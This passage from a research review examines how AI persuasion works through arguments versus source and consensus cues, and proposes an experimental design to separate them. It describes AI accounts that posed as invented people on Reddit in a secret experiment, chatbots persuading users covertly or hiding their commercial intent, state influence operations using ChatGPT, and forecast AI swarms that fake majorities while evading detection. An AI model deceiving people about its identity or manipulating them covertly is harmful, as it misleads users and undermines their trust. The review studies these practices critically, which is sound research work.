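| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |

Only Gemma showed a clear illusory truth effect. Repetition raised its truth ratings substantially, and more than any of its other ratings. All of Qwen's ratings rose, importance the most, which suggests a general preference for familiar posts. Repetition did not affect GPT-5-nano's truth ratings but lowered its interest ratings. Llama rated repeated posts as slightly truer but less appealing. Testing only one of these models could have led a researcher to conclude that repetition has a strong effect, a slight one or none.

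Even Gemma is a poor substitute for a person. Its truth ratings rose by almost a point, whereas in Pillai and Fazio's experiment, reading a headline three times raised people's ratings by only 0.2 points on a six-point scale. The number of repetitions and the material differed, but the gap is large. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in Gemma's ratings as the statement itself did. Identical runs gave almost identical answers, so the study's 336,000 ratings do not resemble the opinions of thousands of people.

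Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Gemma may be the most realistic of the four models for simulating misinformation, but they could identify it only because psychologists had already measured the effect in people. Nobody has comparable human results for a chatbot that claims an invented medical degree, so we can't tell which model would predict them. Memory is another obstacle, because people soon forget who told them what, as Pillai and Fazio found, while a model with the whole conversation in its context can check.

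Model listeners are still useful for screening messages before a human trial. If a supposedly neutral paraphrase changes the answers of several models as much as a new argument does, the paraphrase may contain an extra reason the researchers missed. If an expert label has no effect on any model, the wording may be too vague to notice. Researchers can screen hundreds of versions this way and use only the few that pass in the human trial.

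## Evidence from use outside the laboratory

Participants in AI persuasion trials have agreed to read a message or talk with a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, people can ignore either one, and whether they read a message may depend on a source cue. Field evidence shows which cues persuaders use and how much attention those cues get, but it rarely shows why anyone changed their mind.

### Invented identities on Reddit

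Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider.

The researchers described their results in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from earlier posts. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

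| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers estimated in their draft that the personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. But they randomly assigned only the three kinds of AI reply, not the human ones. The human success rate of 3% covers anyone who replied directly to a post, however carelessly, while each AI reply was chosen by another model as the best of 16 candidates. The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they later disappeared from the forum. If none of those posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall success rate would fall from about 15% to 7%, which is still above the human rate, though the same correction might lower that rate too.

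The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The CMV Mod Team (2025) then told users in *META* that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators objected that the researchers had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, experimented on people without their consent, and switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

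The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would stay unpublished (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes the university as saying that the researchers decided this "of their own accord". They withdrew the work because of the ethical objections, and nobody had shown that the numbers were wrong.

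The moderators later released the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label all 1,532 of them. According to these labels, the AI accounts invented a personal identity, such as being a lawyer, a survivor or an immigrant, in 43% of comments, but claimed formal credentials in only 4%. About 65% of comments appealed to direct experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research. In 16%, the appeal was to what other people believe or expect, the closest category to a frequency cue. Jaidka and Ahmed checked a sample of 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors, but for the authority labels they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme.

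These figures measure the AI's propensity to claim false identities. They can't be used to tell whether those identities persuaded anyone, because the Zurich researchers did not vary whether the AI could claim one. The released archive also does not record which kind of reply each comment was. Even if comments with invented identities had won more deltas, the reason might have been that the AI used such identities mostly on topics where posters were easier to persuade.

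An invented identity is also hard to separate from the argument it supports. One AI account claimed to have received poor care in a foreign hospital. In a debate about travelling abroad for surgery, that claim would make the speaker seem well informed, but it would also be evidence, so removing the false identity would remove the evidence too. An experimenter could keep the story and change only the speaker's connection to it, for example by having the account say that it happened to a stranger.

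### A front research centre and seven invented journalists

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two covert influence campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and banned the ChatGPT accounts behind them. Antoniuk (2026) summarises both campaigns in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

Russian operators appeared to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They ran it through "Mia Clark", an invented person named in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The centre hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own honest research. Because these researchers were real, checking that they existed would not have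 exposed the false cue, which was the centre's apparent independence.

The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these fabrications circulated so widely that fact-checkers examined them and officials issued denials.

Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

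NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, across the campaigns, stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. An editor first has to accept an article with an invented byline. Once it is published, readers also see the publication's name, a real source cue, alongside the false byline. But the comparison is not an experiment, and the difference in reach may be partly because articles differ from comments in length and content, and publications already have readers.

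None of this evidence measures whether people believed the claims. A fact-check shows that a claim circulated, and a follower count shows how many people could have seen an article. NPR also reports that the operators claimed to have prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament, but they made such claims in reports to their superiors, whom they had good reason to impress.

### Synthetic consensus as a forecast

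The journalists and the research centre were false source cues. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about a false frequency cue on a much larger scale. They describe a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue shared goals across platforms, vary their wording and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these personas. They could make a fringe view look like a majority view by posting the same narrative in many separate communities and liking one another's posts. Their varied wording would hide their common origin from software that looks for copied messages.

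Schroeder and colleagues call the resulting harms "conditional claims" and say they separate documented trends from projections. The table sorts the main steps of their argument the same way.

| Step | Evidence they give | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns use AI | Deepfakes in four countries' 2024 elections | Swarms that run with little supervision |
| Fake accounts imitate agreement | Simple botnets that copy messages | Agents that pass as independent people |
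| Beliefs change | AI changed beliefs in laboratory studies | A false majority changes public opinion |

The last step has the weakest support. Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence". But in the largest trial of AI persuasion, chatbots that emphasised social norms did worse than chatbots that supplied facts. That trial tests their warning only loosely, because one chatbot reporting a majority view differs from hundreds of accounts that appear to be a majority. Trials with several agents are closer tests, but their participants knew they were talking with AI, and a swarm would hide that.

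Their main historical example also counts against their forecast. In 2016, a Russian organisation ran a large operation on Twitter with human staff. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI would remove the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back, and that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust, which opinion measures could miss. But the 2016 figures show a problem of reach, which cheaper posts would not solve unless the AI agents also won followers in communities that had ignored earlier accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect the agents to do so, and that part of the forecast most needs testing.

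### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A chatbot that people already use doesn't have to win followers. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- The covert group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
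- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

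The large overt effect suggests that laboratory trials measure something real about the conversations they study, but their estimates don't forecast the average effect on everyone who uses a chatbot. That average depends on both how many users have a persuasive conversation and how much it moves them. An average of 0.034 would result if about one user in eleven had a covert exchange that worked as well as the overt one, or if every user had one and it hardly worked. Under the first explanation, a covert chatbot could be much more influential on a subject that people raise every day.

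Timing may also have favoured the overt conversation. It came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than that of a remark in the second week. The covert estimate is imprecise. Assuming three equal groups and no adjustment for earlier opinions, its 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12, and even the top of that range is only a third of the overt effect. But if a company covertly influenced a hundred million users, a true effect of one percentage point would change a million answers.

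Hiding the intent to persuade does not by itself make persuasion fail. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book to keep, some with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. They picked sponsored books considerably more often when the chatbot tried to persuade them than when it or a search page only displayed those books prominently. This held even when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. Participants had come to choose a book, so the subject always came up, and few people have a settled opinion about a book they haven't read.

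Kalla did not vary prestige or consensus, so the experiment cannot show whether the covert chatbot would have been more persuasive with an invented economist or a false majority, or less persuasive without any experts to cite. Eight weeks would be long enough to repeat a claim many times in separate conversations, as in the experiments on illusory truth, but measuring the effect of repetition would require another group whose chatbot made each claim only once.

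### Whether real-world effects are missing

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in trials, people would have noticed by now. Tadepalli describes studies as "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and treat the chatbot as a trusted source. The argument relies on three main pieces of evidence, which differ in strength.

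The weakest evidence comes from the US midterm elections in November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that successful AI messages should have helped Republicans beat their polls. But polls already include voters whom an advertisement persuaded earlier, so the comparison could reveal only very late changes. Polls also miss for many reasons, and a four-point miss could easily hide a one-point effect. Using AI to make a video is also different from having a chatbot answer a voter's objections.

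Text messages match the trials more closely. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used AI to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli cites its report that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, 170 to 340 would stay engaged that long. If the conversations changed answers at the same rate as Kalla's overt one, they would win over 36 to 71 voters. Even conversations as persuasive as any in a laboratory could therefore make no visible difference to the result.

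Tadepalli's third piece of evidence is that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. That evidence is out of date. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated the Russian campaign of October 2026 as Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The rating weakens the claim that even the most determined operators fail, but it provides little evidence about AI's own persuasive power. OpenAI commented that the campaign closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

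The absence of visible effects is good evidence against very large ones. If chatbots were moving whole electorates by ten points, ordinary polling would probably show it. Small effects are harder to detect. A simple randomised experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in a close vote. Nobody has run a field experiment of that size on false experts or false majorities, and influence operations do not randomly assign their audiences. However, the difficulty of detecting small effects is not a reason to assume they exist.

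Simon also counts attention among several obstacles, but considers changing a view that someone already holds even harder. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

If attention is scarce, source and frequency cues may matter more outside the laboratory than inside it, because they can also affect what people choose to read. Participants in a trial read the message whoever it comes from, so the trial measures only the cue's effect on belief after reading. In the quizzes on prestige, people used others' popularity to decide whom to consult. The invented journalists exploited a similar choice when they persuaded editors to publish them, and a false majority might do the same by making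 a post look popular enough to open.

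## A test design that separates arguments from cues

To find out how much of a chatbot's influence comes from its arguments and how much from cues, researchers have to vary the two independently. Most AI persuasion trials varied only one or changed both at once. The design proposed below combines steps that researchers have mostly tried separately. It begins with short written messages, because a fixed text is easier to control than a conversation.

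### Rating arguments with their sources hidden

Researchers first need strong and weak arguments for the same claim. The Missouri researchers chose theirs by readers' reactions. Kim objects in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (2025) that this method doesn't explain what makes an argument strong. An experiment using arguments chosen this way could show only that arguments readers already found persuasive are persuasive.

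Raters who do not take part in the trial could instead answer three separate questions about each argument:

- If the evidence is as described, how strongly does it support the claim?
- Is the evidence real?
- How much would readers like the claim to be true?

Researchers would then choose pairs of arguments that differ on the first question but match on the other two, in length, and in number of checkable facts. For the claim that people with back pain should keep moving, the strong argument might describe a trial that randomly assigned 400 patients to bed rest or normal activity. The weak argument might describe four neighbours, aged 41 to 63, who kept moving and were back at work within eight days. Both give precise details, but only the trial includes a comparison with similar people who stayed in bed.

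Raters should not see who made an argument, because knowing can change how they judge its logic. In *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. The fallacious comments scored 2.40 out of 5 without a label, but 3.35 when labelled as written by a human.

An argument's text can contain cues, so hiding the author's name is not always enough. Two of the eight fallacies in that experiment were appeals to authority and appeals to the majority, so a careful rater might rate an argument lower for containing the words "most doctors agree". Researchers should remove such phrases before the arguments are rated, then add them back as the cue being tested.

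Language models could do some of the rating, because the three main models that Nahar and colleagues tested gave much the same ratings whatever the label. But they disagreed about how much worse the fallacious comments were. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them 1.24 points below the sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them 0.66 points below. Using several models and some human experts would therefore be safer than using a single model.

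### Crossing the arguments with a cue

Each participant then reads a strong or a weak argument, with or without a cue, such as a professor's signature. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman crossed arguments and sources this way, and Qi and Lerman ran a similar test on language models instead of people. The invented results below show how many points each message moves belief, compared with a control group that reads about an unrelated topic.

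| | No cue | Cue | Added by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Weak argument | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Advantage of the strong argument | 6 | 3 | |

The cue adds 3 points to the strong argument and 6 to the weak one, so it halves the strong argument's advantage from 6 points to 3. Statisticians call this 3-point change an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the other.

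This pattern suggests that the cue replaces scrutiny. Readers who see the signature may assume that a professor would not offer a bad argument, and so examine it less closely. Without the signature, readers have to judge the argument themselves, and many notice that four neighbours prove little. The signature helps the weak argument most because closer reading would expose its flaws.

Nahar and colleagues found a similar pattern. Sound comments averaged about 3.8 under every label, but fallacious comments scored higher under the human label, which narrowed the gap from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. Participants who saw this label, or one saying that a human had written the comments with AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, which fits the idea that they checked less. However, participants rated the comments' logic and did not say whether they believed the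 conclusions. Unlabelled comments scored like those labelled as AI, which is odd because many readers would presumably think a human wrote them.

The pattern could also arise without any loss of scrutiny, for example if readers are already near the top of the scale. Suppose they start at 80%, and the weak argument takes them to 84% and the strong one to 90%. If the signature is independent evidence that raises the weak argument's readers from 84% to 90%, it multiplies their odds by about 1.7. The same evidence would raise the strong argument's readers from 90% to only 94%, so the strong argument's advantage would fall from 6 points to 4 even though everyone read carefully and reasoned correctly. The advantage would stay almost the same if readers started at 50%, so researchers should choose claims that people are unsure about.

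The strong argument and the signature may also give readers some of the same information. In Missouri, strong arguments made their author seem better qualified. A reader who has inferred from the argument that the writer is an expert learns less from the signature. A professor's support for a weak argument may suggest that better reasons exist, in which case it would be sensible to give that support some weight.

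Moving the signature would help distinguish these explanations. If the signature reduces scrutiny, it should help the weak argument most when it comes before the message, because readers cannot skip checking what they have already read. If it works as evidence, it should have about the same effect before or after the message. Researchers could also plant a small error, such as percentages that add up to 120, and see whether fewer readers notice it when the signature comes first.

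### True, false and uninformative cues

To tell whether a cue exploits people, researchers can compare three versions of it, which are easy to construct in a quiz with two possible answers:

- **True.** Participants read that an adviser got 16 of 20 earlier questions right, and it did.
- **False.** Participants read the same sentence about an adviser that got only 10 right.
- **Disclosed.** Participants see the same record but also learn that a computer attached it to the adviser at random.

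The true and false versions of the adviser's record look identical to participants who cannot check them, so any difference in their beliefs would be due to chance. The justified belief, however, differs between versions. If someone moves from 50% to 80% on the adviser's word, the move is about right with the true record and 30 points too large with the false one. Comparing beliefs between the two versions is useful only if participants can check the record, for example by pressing a button that takes ten seconds to show the adviser's past answers. The comparison would then show whether people check and whether checking protects them.

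The disclosed version shows how much of the cue's effect depends on people believing the cue is informative. Suppose a weak argument moves belief by 4 points with no cue, 10 with a false cue, and 5 when people are told the cue means nothing. The false cue then adds 6 points, and disclosure removes 5 of them. The remaining 1-point effect is harder to defend as reasoning and may come from habit.

In the prestige quizzes, players who saw meaningless copy counts had to work out for themselves that the counts were meaningless. Telling them so would be a more direct test.

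Telling people that a record is random may make them doubt the whole message, and their belief could then fall below that of the group without a cue. To allow for this, the group without a cue should also read a notice that something is random, such as the order of the questions.

### Matching reasons, words and exposures

Testing consensus and familiarity requires more versions of a message, because adding speakers usually also adds reasons and repetition. The table gives five versions of a message about back pain. Neutral text on another subject pads each version to 150 words.

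| Version | Speakers | Distinct reasons | Times the claim appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single statement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repetition | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Agreement | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| More reasons | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement and more reasons | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Repetition minus the single statement gives the effect of familiarity. Agreement minus repetition gives the effect of having three speakers, since both versions have the same reasons and exposures. More reasons minus repetition gives the effect of extra content. Comparing the last two versions shows whether agreement still helps when each speaker adds something new. This comparison uses the same one-agent control that trials with groups of agents need.

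Derex and colleagues describe an experiment that matched exposures in this way. Some participants learned twice from the same person, and others learned once from each of two people. Information passed on better when it came from two people, but the experiment measured learning, not persuasion.

To test for conformist bias, researchers could tell participants that 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group agreed, while keeping the group's size and the arguments constant.

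### Giving a chatbot permission to use cues

In a live conversation, the chatbot writes the messages, but researchers can randomise what it is allowed to do. One version can both cite experts and describe what most people think, while the others can do only one of these or neither. All versions can give reasons and evidence.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used this method to remove evidence from a chatbot's attempts to talk Americans out of conspiracy theories. Ordinary conversations reduced belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it reduced belief by only 3.8 points.

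The chatbot also changed its other tactics under the ban. A language model rated the first message of each conversation, and the researchers grouped the ratings into broader strategies. The use of facts fell by 1.9 standard deviations and references to sources and experts fell by 0.8, while the use of stories and metaphors rose by 1.8 and appeals to harm and empathy rose by 0.6. The 7-point loss therefore does not measure the value of evidence alone, because the ban also reduced source cues and increased the use of stories.

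A ban on cues could cause the same problem in reverse. Suppose citing experts increases persuasion by 3 points, but a chatbot that cannot cite them adds more evidence, which increases it by 2 points. The ban would then reduce persuasion by only 1 point. That figure correctly measures what the ban would achieve, which is what a regulator needs, but it underestimates the effect of the cue.

Chatbots may often disobey their instructions. In the DeepMind evaluation, most replies contained no manipulative tactics even when researchers had told the model to use them. Researchers should therefore record which tactics the chatbot uses under each set of instructions, but still compare the groups as they assigned them. If they dropped the conversations in which the chatbot cited an expert despite being told not to, they might mostly be dropping the most stubborn listeners.

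The core arguments should also stay the same. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, checked this by having GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each participant's messages in one sentence. The full texts differed between four persuasion strategies, but the summaries largely overlapped. Such summaries are a good check on topic but a weaker one on quality, since a message citing the trial and one citing the four neighbours could both be summarised as "people with back pain should keep moving". Blind raters should therefore also score a sample of the conversations for argument quality.

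A stricter method would have the chatbot write two drafts of every reply, with the same argument but only one containing a cue, and have a computer choose between them at random. The chatbot could then no longer cite experts only to people who resist. Researchers would need to check that the drafts differ only in the cue, and a cue early in a conversation could still affect everything the listener says afterwards.

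### Replaying edited transcripts

Researchers could take transcripts of 100 finished conversations, prepare versions of each with and without the cue, and randomly assign each new participant to read one version. The edited copy might change "Professor Lee, who runs a spine clinic, recommends walking" to "Lee, who lives near a spine clinic, recommends walking". Everything else, including the original listener's objections, stays the same.

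AI persuasion seems to keep much of its effect when people read without replying. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the participant had about 79% of the effect of a conversation, with an interval from 58% to 101%. But the replies in a replayed transcript address someone else's objections. Researchers should therefore match new readers to transcripts from people who held the same view for similar reasons, and measure how much the unedited transcripts persuade them. If the originals have almost no effect on new readers, researchers can learn little about live conversations by comparing edited versions.

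The live trial shows what happens when a chatbot may use cues and adapt to the listener, while the replay shows the effect of the cue when the chatbot cannot compensate for losing it.

### Whether cues make people less accurate

Part of the experiment should use quiz questions, with the chatbot arguing for the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others.

Average accuracy can hide large effects. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 79% of participants adopted the adviser's answer on the last question, yet accuracy only fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% afterwards. The adviser was right about half the time, so it corrected roughly as many people as it misled. In their third experiment, the adviser always argued against a correct answer on the last question, and only 71% of participants were still right afterwards.

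Researchers should therefore report separately how often people follow good and bad advice. In an invented example, people who disagree with an adviser follow its advice 70% of the time when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. Giving the adviser an expert title raises these figures to 80% and 65%. The gap between the two rates falls from 30 points to 15, so the title makes people worse at telling good advice from bad.

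Whether this makes them less accurate depends on the adviser:

| Adviser is right | Accuracy without the title | Accuracy with the title |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 65% | 57.5% |
| 90% of the time | 69% | 75.5% |

In this example, the title helps people if the adviser is right more than about 71% of the time when they disagree with it. Every effective cue would look harmful in an experiment that used only false answers and helpful in one that used only true answers.

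### How many participants the design needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level, which means a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of the expected size and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. This requires the expected effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the experiment were repeated.

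If σ is the standard deviation of the belief ratings and δ is the effect, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / δ² for a comparison of two groups, and

n = 4 × 2.8² × σ² / δ² for an interaction between four groups.

Estimating the interaction requires more people because the estimate includes chance variation from all four groups. The table uses a standard deviation of 20 points.

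| What researchers want to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A 2-point difference between two groups | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| A 2-point interaction | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| A 3-point interaction, as in the invented example | 1,400 | 5,600 |

A study large enough to show that a cue works is therefore too small to show reliably that it works better with weak arguments, unless the difference is large. Combining strong and weak arguments with four cue conditions (none, true, false and disclosed) would produce eight groups, with about 25,000 participants in total. Where participants cannot check the cue, researchers could merge the true and false conditions when analysing beliefs and recruit fewer people.

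Most comparisons in the first experiment of *Just the Facts* had 80% power only for differences of at least 6 to 7 points. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, but the estimate is compatible with a loss of up to 6 points. Final ratings after ordinary conversations had a standard deviation of 24.6. Using that figure instead of 20 would raise the required sample sizes for a 2-point effect to about 2,370 and 4,750 people per group.

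Asking for a rating before the message can reduce the number of participants needed. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one roughly halves the required sample. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could detect differences of about 1.5 points with around 300 people in each of six groups, probably in part because they averaged three questions and measured each person's change. But judging a claim when they first see it seems to make people less swayed by its repetition, so the familiarity groups should skip the earlier rating, even though this requires more people.

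### Removing a cue changes the text

A problem with this design is that removing a cue also changes other features of the message. Deleting "a professor of medicine recommends this" makes the message shorter, less formal and less medical. Fong and Grimmer explain in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* why random assignment does not solve this problem. It makes the groups of readers comparable, but the texts they read still differ in more than the cue.

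In their invented example, negativity in campaign advertisements reduces turnout by 8 percentage points. Negative advertisements also discuss policy less often, and discussing policy raises turnout, so a simple comparison shows a reduction of 10.7 points, even if researchers assign the advertisements at random. The comparison is reliable only if the advertisements' other features are unrelated to negativity or have no effect on turnout.

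The problem is common. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles in two leading political science journals that used texts as treatments. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% had a possible confound of this kind, and 97% used a single text for each condition, which limits the finding to that text even if the edit changes nothing but the feature being studied.

Their remedy is to write many versions of the same argument. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they used 100 wordings of the argument that the United States had made a legal commitment to the territory. The argument raised support by 5.2 points out of 100, and by 2.7 in a repeat of the experiment. Many of the texts mentioned dates, which might have raised support by making the commitment seem more serious. Because some texts had no dates, the researchers could adjust for this after the experiment, and the estimates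 fell only to 4.7 and 2.5.

An experiment on cues could likewise use 40 messages on different claims, with several experts, institutions and phrasings. It needs many messages as well as many people because a cue's effect may vary between messages. Suppose the true effect varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. With only 10 messages, that variation alone would make the average too uncertain to detect a 2-point effect with 80% power, however many people took part. With 40 messages, the experiment could reach 80% power, but it would need about 2,800 people per group instead of the 1,570 needed if the effect were the same for every message.

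Researchers can also adjust statistically for accidental differences between texts. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, warn that adjusting for everything in a text leaves no comparable texts without the cue, because the full text reveals whether the cue is present. They propose removing information about the cue from a numerical summary of the text, then adjusting for the rest, which reduced errors in their simulations. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, instead use a language model's internal representation of each text.

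Neither method can fix a badly planned comparison. If every message that mentions a professor also describes a clinical trial, and no other message does, researchers cannot separate the effects of the two. They should also not adjust for consequences of the cue. If a title works partly by making a message sound authoritative, adjusting for that tone would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

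Researchers who look for influential cues only after reading the results may pick out a phrase that appeared in persuasive conversations by chance and conclude that it had an effect. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) recommends that they split the data, find cues in one part and estimate the effects of those cues in the other.

Where possible, the cue should stay outside the message. Researchers can change a signature, a profile or a counter showing how many people agree without changing the argument's wording. They need edited transcripts mainly for cues that a chatbot works into its sentences.

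### Testimony is evidence

Real expertise is evidence, so listeners can be right to give weight to the signature, and the crossed design allows for this. The true and disclosed versions help show whether the change in belief is reasonable.

Arguments are harder to separate from cues when the testimony is itself the argument. In an experiment with 1,435 participants, Kim compared two kinds of article about the effects of climate change on Miami. One explained how scientists had reached their conclusions, and the other relied mainly on the scientists' authority. Readers accepted the message more when the article explained the evidence, but their support for climate policies did not increase in the same way. Researchers could include a message of each kind, because removing the experts from an article that relies on them would leave almost nothing to test.

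### Why mediation analysis cannot replace the design

Researchers often study how a message works by asking participants how credible or convincing they found it. They then use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the message's effect passed through that reaction.

Kim also told some readers that an AI had written the article and others that a human had. This label had no direct effect on persuasion, but the mediation analysis suggested that the human label helped indirectly by making the message seem more credible. Kim randomized the label but not how credible readers found the article, so this conclusion requires that nothing else made people both find the article credible and agree with it. People who already worry about climate change would probably do both.

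Cues in a text are easier to study than readers' reactions to them, such as trust. Fong and Grimmer point out that everyone who reads the same text receives the same features, while reactions differ from reader to reader. Researchers can randomly assign a cue such as a professor's signature, but not the trust readers place in the professor.

Researchers can at least influence scrutiny by asking half the participants to list two weaknesses in the argument before giving their opinion. If the cue in the invented example works by replacing scrutiny, the strong argument's advantage in this group should recover from 3 points towards 6. Looking for weaknesses may also make people more hostile to the message, so another group could list one strength and one weakness to help show whether hostility explains the result.

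### Deceiving participants

A false cue works only if participants believe it, so the experiment has to deceive some of them. The Reddit experiment showed what can go wrong when researchers deceive people without consent. Jones and colleagues instead told participants on the consent form that the study involved some deception and that they would learn the details at the end. In the debriefing, they explained that the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for specific answers, and they listed every question with its correct answer.

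Consent of this kind may make people more suspicious than in ordinary life. That would probably make false cues look weaker than they are, though it would affect all the groups equally. Researchers don't have to reveal on the form which part of the study is false.

Debriefing may also fail to undo the deception. A repeated claim can seem true for weeks, and participants may remember the claim after forgetting the correction. The debriefing should give the correct answer to each question, since specific corrections work better against repetition than general warnings. Researchers should measure belief again right after the debriefing and some weeks later, and contact participants who still believe something false.

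Researchers can limit the harm by choosing claims carefully. They could attach false cues only to true health claims, such as the advice to keep moving, so that nobody leaves with dangerous advice. They could use trivia to test whether false cues make people less accurate. They should invent the experts and institutions, because a false statement under a real doctor's name could damage that doctor's reputation and mislead anyone who later sees a screenshot.
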